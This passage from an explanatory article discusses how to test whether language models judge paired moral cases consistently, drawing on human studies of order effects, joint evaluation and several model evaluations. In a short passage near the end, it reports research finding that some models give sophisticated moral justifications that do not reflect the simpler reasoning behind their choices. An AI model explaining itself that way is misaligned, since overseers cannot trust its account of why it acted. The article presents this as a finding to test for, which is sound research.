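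The researchers also count all three of Llama's pairs in this scenario as contradictory, but on even weaker grounds. In one response, the right choice "depends on" motives and consequences. In another, it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. The researchers translated "depends on" as "if and only if". Even on that reading, the two statements don't contradict each other, because they can both be true when their conditions are both met or both unmet. So at least five of the seven contradictions behind the 78% figure are doubtful.

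Logic does have the advantage of showing exactly which statements are supposed to conflict, which makes mistakes like these easier to find. It could be more useful in a principle-then-case test, where the model has already stated its exceptions. The promise principle could become:

$$\text{promised} \land \neg\text{released} \land \neg\text{serious harm} \land \neg\text{lie or threat} \rightarrow \text{obligatory to keep it}$$

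Given the facts of each case, a program could then flag the verdict about Tom's bike as a contradiction and accept the one about the airport. The program couldn't determine whether "I should be able to make it" was a promise, so the tester would still have to ask the model.

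## Does showing both cases together change the result?

People often judge two moral cases differently when they see them together, and the case they see first can change their verdict on the second. Language models may do the same, but none of the moral tests described so far show a model the same pairs both together and separately.

In *separate presentation*, the model gets each case in its own fresh context, which tests whether its verdicts agree when nothing prompts it to compare the cases. In *joint presentation*, both cases appear in one context, which tests whether the model identifies them as alike and answers consistently. Joint presentation also reveals the purpose of the test, since a model that reads about Emma's and Laura's cancelled days off together can easily infer that the tester is checking whether names matter.

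### Why comparison changes judgments

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would pay a computer programmer. One candidate had better grades, while the other had written more programs in the language the job required. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one. A later review, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, gives the average offers:

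| | Grade average 4.9 out of 5, 10 programs | Grade average 3.0 out of 5, 70 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate seen alone | $32,700 | $26,800 |
| Both seen together | $31,200 | $33,200 |

Students offered more for good grades when they saw one candidate, and slightly more for experience when they saw both. (The preference for experience was not statistically significant by itself, but the change between the two conditions was.)

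Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent average, but had little idea whether 10 programs was a lot. When they saw 10 next to 70, they could tell that it wasn't, so they gave experience more weight.

Fairness can be easy to evaluate when an option is shown alone. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White about a dispute between neighbours. When people saw two settlements together, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

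Neither arrangement is always better. Comparison helped the students use relevant information about experience, but it can also draw attention to a trivial difference. Someone who compares two applicants with test scores of 610 and 590 will prefer the first, even if 20 points hardly matter.

In moral tests, showing cases together or separately matters most for ladders. A model that sees only one price may not treat £500 as a larger loss than £150, because it has no reference point. If it sees every price at once, it can put them in order. A tester can make a single price easier to judge by stating, for example, that the trip cost Emma a week's pay.

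### Two dilemmas at once

*If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2018) compared two versions of the trolley problem. In the *divert* version, flipping a switch sends a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one worker instead of three. In the *drop* version, a switch opens a trapdoor under a large man, whose body slows the boxcar enough for five other workers to escape.

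Barak-Corren and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to three groups. Two groups saw one version each, and 75.5% of the first would divert the boxcar, while 41% of the second would drop the man. The third group faced both emergencies at once and had time to flip only one switch. In that group, 45% chose to drop the man, 18.1% to divert the boxcar, and 37.2% did nothing.

The fall from 75.5% to 18.1% looks dramatic, but much of it could come from adding a second option. Someone willing to flip either switch has a good reason to save five people instead of three. Suppose everyone who would drop the man would also divert the boxcar. The separate groups then imply these choices if the comparison changed nobody's principles:

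| Choice | Expected if principles stay the same | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the man | 41% | 45% |
| Divert the boxcar | 34.5% | 18.1% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% | 37.2% |

On this estimate, the comparison led about 16% of people to abandon the distinction between the two acts, and the largest increase was in people choosing to do nothing. The figure is rough because each group had only about 100 people. The result fits the researchers' explanation that people who compare cases look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" and "don't harm anyone" are easy to state, but few people can explain why killing someone as a side effect might be more acceptable than killing someone as a means.

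This experiment asked for one choice between the dilemmas, so it can't show whether someone thinks both acts are permissible. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also asks for a single choice. Its prompt describes two situations and asks which is morally worse, and the researchers present each pair in both orders. This suits a study of how models rank values, but if two cases differ only in a nurse's name, the sensible answer is "neither", which the prompt doesn't allow. A joint test of consistency should ask for a verdict on each case.

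### The first case affects the second

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts.

They repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, report these average ratings, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad):

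| Act | When rated first | When rated second |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a man in front of the boxcar | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Diverting the boxcar with a switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Among people who saw the switch case first, 24% rated the two acts the same, compared with 45% of those who saw the push case first. The order affected philosophers no less than non-philosophers. Making people wait 15 seconds and asking them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce the effect.

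The higher rate of agreement isn't necessarily an improvement. Many philosophers accept the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. That doctrine would justify different ratings, and the order of the two cases doesn't affect whether it is true.

Condemnation seems to carry over from one case to the next more easily than approval. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) describes an experiment in which 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when they judged it first, but only 78% did after judging the push case. Acceptance of pushing hardly changed (46% when judged first and 48% when judged second).

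The order of the cases may also influence which principle someone endorses afterwards. In a blog post about the first study, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed double effect if they saw the switch case first, compared with 46% if they saw the push case first. The 2015 study did not find this effect, with 59% and 62% endorsing the doctrine, but it also used other cases, and only 66 of its philosophers took a version close to the original. A principle-then-case test avoids the problem by asking for the principle before showing the model any cases.

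### Four set-ups for a language model

A person who judges two cases in succession may remember the first, which is why Hsee and colleagues say that successive judgments have a joint "flavor". A tester can control what a language model has in its context much more precisely, and has at least four options:

| Set-up | What is in the context for the second verdict | What agreement may show |
|---|---|---|
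| Fresh contexts | The second case only | The verdicts agree unprompted |
| One prompt with both cases | Both cases and usually the first verdict | The model treats the cases alike when it can compare them |
| Successive turns in one conversation | Both cases and the first verdict | The model recognises the likeness, or repeats itself |
| Successive turns with the first answer removed | Both cases, but not the first verdict | The model recognises the likeness without an answer to copy |

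Chat software normally resends the earlier messages to the model at each turn, so in the fourth set-up the tester can replace the model's first answer with a neutral reply, such as "I have read the case", before asking about the second case. This removes the written answer, but the first case may still affect the second answer, because the model may work out a verdict on the first case while it reasons about the second.

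When both cases are in one prompt, the model's first verdict can still influence its second, unless it settled both in its reasoning before answering. The tester therefore needs to present the cases in both orders.

### Carry-over and repetition

*Carry-over* is the influence of an earlier case, or the answer to it, on a later verdict. Wiegmann and colleagues measure it by comparing verdicts on the later case with those of people who judged that case alone. Testers can do the same with a model by comparing how often it gives a particular verdict when the case comes second with how often it gives that verdict in a fresh context.

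*Anchoring* is a kind of carry-over in which a later answer stays too close to an earlier one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found signs of it using what amounts to an invariance pair. They asked people to choose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, and stated either how many people would be saved or how many would die. On the first problem, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. Everyone then answered a similar problem with the opposite wording, and their choices shifted towards the choices made under the first wording. Comparing each person's two answers therefore understates the effect of wording.

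A model that sees both cases in one conversation can also repeat its earlier verdict. Suppose it answers "wrong" 60% of the time in a disputed version of the day-off case, whether the nurse is Emma or Laura. If each case is presented in a fresh context, the two verdicts will differ 48% of the time through sampling noise alone. If the cases share a conversation, and the second answer copies the first 90% of the time and is otherwise independent, the verdicts will differ only about 5% of the time. The model will look consistent even though chance still determines which verdict both nurses get.

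Repetition of this kind may also explain why the students who judged both Chip and Tyrone gave nearly identical answers.

Must-change pairs help to distinguish repetition from recognition. Here are invented results for three models, using the disputed case for the name variant and the golf case for the emergency variant:

| Model | Name changes: verdict flips in fresh contexts | In one conversation | Golf becomes an emergency: verdict changes in fresh contexts | In one conversation |
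|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by the first case | 48% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Usually copies its first verdict | 48% | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| Recognises which cases are alike | 48% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

If the tester used only the name variant, the second and third models would look the same. The emergency variant shows that the second model still condemns the manager even when he has a very good reason.

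Copying can also hide a real bias. If an edit produces an excess flip rate of 16 percentage points when each case is shown in a fresh context, a model that copies its first answer 90% of the time will show an excess of only 1.6 points when both cases are shown in the same conversation.

### What is known about models

*TPvG* (2026) compared single decisions with series of decisions in a task with a trade-off between keeping money and avoiding harm to someone else. Models kept more money when they decided trial by trial than in either one-shot version, and people showed the same broad pattern. Feedback during the series affected some models more than others. This is evidence that the format of a test can change moral choices, but the study didn't use paired cases, so it can't show whether the format makes verdicts more consistent.

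Outside morality, Marks and Vollberg's study of feelings about money did compare the two kinds of presentation. Two models distinguished the amounts much better when shown all of them together, which fits Hsee's explanation. However, rating how it feels to win £12 is very different from judging a broken promise.

Vitali and Banaji asked each model their questions in one session, so carry-over between questions could have influenced its ratings of Person X, but their design can't measure how much.

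### An experiment that would separate the effects

A direct test would put the same moral pairs through all four set-ups, in both orders. It might use 100 invariance pairs and 50 must-change pairs, with five runs per order. The first answer in each two-turn conversation can also serve as the fresh-context answer, as long as the opening message doesn't mention a second case. The main experiment would then need 6,000 responses per model:

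| Set-up | Responses per pair | Responses for 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with both cases | 10 | 1,500 |
| Successive turns, including the fresh-context answers | 20 | 3,000 |
| Successive turns with the first answer removed | 10 | 1,500 |

Each set-up also needs its own noise floor. When both cases appear in one conversation, the tester can measure it by presenting the same unedited case in both turns and counting how often the verdict changes. Rerunning the case in a fresh context would give far too high a noise floor for a model that copies its earlier answer within a conversation.

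Three comparisons would then help to identify the cause of any difference:

- *Fresh contexts against successive turns with the answer removed* shows the effect of having read the other case.
- *Successive turns with and without the first answer* shows the effect of that answer. The tester can check this by writing the first answer for the model, "wrong" in half the runs and "not wrong" in the rest, and seeing whether the second verdict follows it.
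- *Fresh contexts against one prompt* shows the combined effect of comparing the cases, writing one verdict after the other and guessing the purpose of the test. To estimate the effect of knowing the purpose, the tester can tell the model in some fresh contexts that the study checks whether names affect verdicts.

Running both orders would also show whether condemnation carries over to the second case more than approval does in models, as it seems to in people. If it does, always showing the worse case first would make models look harsher than they are when they judge one case at a time.

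## What does passing a consistency test show?

A model that condemned every act would pass every invariance test. It would give Emma's manager and Laura's manager the same verdict, but would also condemn a manager whose ward was full of crash victims. A high invariance score therefore means little unless the model's verdicts also change when they should.

### Scoring stability and sensitivity together

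The name variant, the emergency variant and the golf case with a crash in another city work best together. Here is how four invented models would do on them:

| Model | Emma becomes Laura: same verdict | Golf becomes an emergency: "wrong" becomes "not wrong" | Crash in another city added: same verdict | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemns everyone | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% | 6% |
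| Condemns unless the story mentions a crash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judges by the manager's reason | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An average would hide these differences, since the model that condemns everyone and the one that looks for a crash would both score 67%. Invariance pairs are also easier to write than must-change pairs. If a test had 900 invariance pairs and 100 must-change pairs, a model that condemned everyone would score 90%.

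The tester should therefore report each rate separately. If the tester needs a single number, the share of cases in which the model passes every comparison is safer than an average, but it works only for cases with a settled verdict. For disputed cases, the tester can report the invariance rate next to the must-change rate from clear cases on the same topic.

### Keeping a verdict when the meaning changes

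Some models do keep their verdicts when they should change them. For *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder and colleagues took 30 short descriptions of good and bad acts from earlier studies and reworded them to change their meaning. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets:

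| | Average change in rating | Correlation between original and reworded items |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 |

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither Centaur's correlation nor Llama's differed significantly from people's, so the evidence is strongest for the two GPT models.

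People's average rating changed sign on eight of the 30 items, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. For example, people approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) but not of one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated the two campaigns 3.86 and 3.81. If a tester had mistaken these items for invariance pairs, GPT-4o-mini would have looked like the most reliable of the four models.

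People's ratings aren't necessarily correct, though. People gave a positive rating (1.76) to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", perhaps because some of them misread it. Other edits were odd enough to look like mistakes, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", although the instructions said that surprising words were not errors. The prisoners item has neither problem. All four models are based on systems from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

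A model can also be too rigid in one respect and too changeable in another. MINT Lab's research summary *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study in which Yuan and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas where both options were defensible. Models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time, and their preferences held even when the dilemma specified bad consequences. But the strongest models gave the same answer to different wordings of a dilemma only 60–80% of the time.

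### Do models change their verdicts when people do?

A model that changes its verdict may be responding to the wrong things. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compares how models' verdicts change with how people's do. Sauter and Schirmer started with ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas, each a choice between keeping and breaking a moral rule. They had GPT-4o edit these by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims close to the person deciding, for example by changing "hostages" to "your family".

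Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5–15 percentage points. Each result combines 60 answers across several question formats and both orders of the options, so sampling noise and position bias are unlikely to explain the change.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, personal ties had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by suffering (10.5) and benefits (8.3). The average effects on the models were in the opposite order.

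A model that agreed with people about the original scenarios didn't necessarily respond to the edits as they did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the original scenarios and OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B on only 35%, but when the edit described suffering, OpenHermes's responses shifted more like people's (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini). With 20 scenarios, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily arise by chance, so small differences between models mean little.

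Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that their study had no controls for morally irrelevant changes, which is the opposite gap from a test that uses only invariance pairs. Some of the shift could therefore come from adding any text, as when neutral stories changed one small model's answers in Shaw and colleagues' experiments. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length as a control would have helped to rule this out.

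### More stable verdicts without better judgment

Training can make a model's verdicts more stable without making them better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma 4 model to write better moral arguments, using the model itself as the judge of their quality. They then tested it on other tasks:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options were in a different order | 14.3% | 6.6% |
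| Siding with the narrator, whichever side told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The order of the options affected the model's verdict less than half as often, but the model was no less swayed by the narrator's side of the story, and its accuracy on fables fell. Some of the gain in stability may come from the model giving its preferred verdict more often. If a model gives that verdict 92% of the time, about 15% of reruns will produce a different verdict from the first run. At 97%, about 6% of reruns will.

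Putting four selected examples in the prompt, without any training, had a more extreme effect. The order of the options changed the verdict only 2.1% of the time, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29% of replies. The researchers trained only one size of model and ran each version of the training once. Their results show that a model can be stable without having good judgment, but not how often this happens. Scores that reward firm preferences could likewise favour rigid models.

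### Right answers from imitation

A model might pass both invariance and must-change tests by imitating moral reasoning. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call this possibility the *facsimile problem* in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. Training data contains many moral judgments, so a model may give a good answer by reproducing a familiar pattern.

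The distinction between competence and imitation matters because imitation may fail in unfamiliar cases. Haas and colleagues, as quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, argue that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

Paired cases can catch crude imitation. A model that had only memorised the usual verdict on a familiar sentence would probably repeat it after a small edit reversed the meaning. Models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on items from published studies but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on reworded versions of those items, which is consistent with memorisation.

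Paired cases can't rule out subtler imitation. A model may have learned from its training data that people excuse a broken promise in an emergency but not for a game of golf. It would then pass the day-off tests whether or not it understood why the difference matters. More varied pairs would rule out more shortcuts, but never all of them. Users would have little reason to care about imitation if it gave the right answer in every case anyone presented, but the danger is that it could fail in cases nobody tested.

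Haas and colleagues therefore recommend combining tests designed to confirm competence with tests designed to disprove it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, on the assumption that a facsimile should fail under such questioning.

A tester can combine this idea with paired cases by asking the model for its reason and then removing that reason from the case. If the model's answer is that the manager acted wrongly only because he wanted to play golf, the verdict should change when he has a good motive instead. An unchanged verdict suggests that the stated reason wasn't the real one, or wasn't the only one.

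Such checks are useful because a model's explanation may be good but have little to do with its choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that some models gave sophisticated moral justifications for choices that reflected much simpler reasoning. All 13 models in the study also showed "near-robotic" consistency across dilemmas, which is unusual by human standards. A model that reasons the same way about every dilemma may be overlooking differences that matter.

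### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also examine the internal components that produce a verdict. Liga and colleagues did this for 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using the phrase pairs their annotators had validated. They wanted to know whether these components respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt.

They first found ten *attention heads* (components that bring in information from earlier words) in each model that affected its moral answers. To measure a head's effect, they gave the model a phrase such as "mocking a crying child", replaced that head's output with its output for "comforting a crying child", and recorded how much the answer changed.

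With "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads accounted for the same share of the total effect in moral pairs as in pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence (a ratio of 1.00). Without it, the ratio was 0.90. So the models seem to judge a theft and a rude remark with largely the same components. These heads do more than detect the word "morally", because without it their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

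Other internal signals did depend mostly on the word "morally". Liga and colleagues broke a model's internal state into *features*, patterns that may correspond to concepts, and found some that seemed to distinguish moral from neutral prompts. But these features responded almost as strongly to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as to a moral phrase that also ended in "is morally". Without "morally", they barely responded even to moral phrases. A researcher who tested only moral prompts could easily have mistaken these features for signs of moral understanding.

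The models did have information about what kind of judgment each phrase called for. When they completed the words "is a matter of", they ranked the annotators' choice highest for 81–92% of phrases, compared with 20% by chance. In seven of the eight models tested further, removing or replacing the internal signal for morality weakened moral preferences by only 2–11%.

Shared components don't show that a model lacks moral competence, because people may also judge morals and manners with one general capacity, though psychologists disagree about this. The results come from short phrases and fairly small models used without their normal chat format, so larger chatbots may work differently.

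### Is a failure more informative than a pass?

Defenders of consistency tests can reply that even if a pass proves little, a failure is informative whether the model reasons or imitates. If changing only a nurse's name changes the verdict by more than sampling noise would, something other than the manager's conduct has influenced the model. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), similarly favour assessing whether a model is reasonable and consistent over comparing its verdicts with a disputed answer key.

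The reply is right about clear failures, but they show only that a model is unreliable, and it may still have some moral competence. Philosophers' judgments of trolley cases depended on the order of the cases, but the philosophers presumably still understood the moral issues. A pass is weak evidence of general competence, because a model can lack competence in many ways, but it can be good evidence against the particular fault the test is designed to detect.

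The value of a failure also depends on how sure we are that the edited feature is irrelevant. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model judges cases on poor grounds, and that such a model would change its verdict after 80% of edits. A model that judges well changes its verdict only if the feature really does matter. The test result then changes the 50% estimate as follows:

| Chance that the feature matters | Chance of poor grounds if the verdict changes | If it stays the same |
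|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 17% |
| 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |

A changed verdict is strong evidence against the model when the feature is almost certainly irrelevant, as a nurse's name is. The evidence gets weaker as it becomes more doubtful that the feature is irrelevant, and in the last row a changed verdict is not evidence either way.

The dilemmas about personal ties show how this can happen. Because people disagree about how much family ties should matter, some would see a model's shift as a proper response to the facts and others as a failure. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive to context a model ought to be.

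A tester can still learn something from a disputed pair if the model's answers are hard to defend on either view. Suppose that changing the victims to family members makes a model more willing to break the rule in half of a set of similar cases and less willing in the other half. Unless some other detail explains the difference, neither side of the dispute would endorse that pattern.
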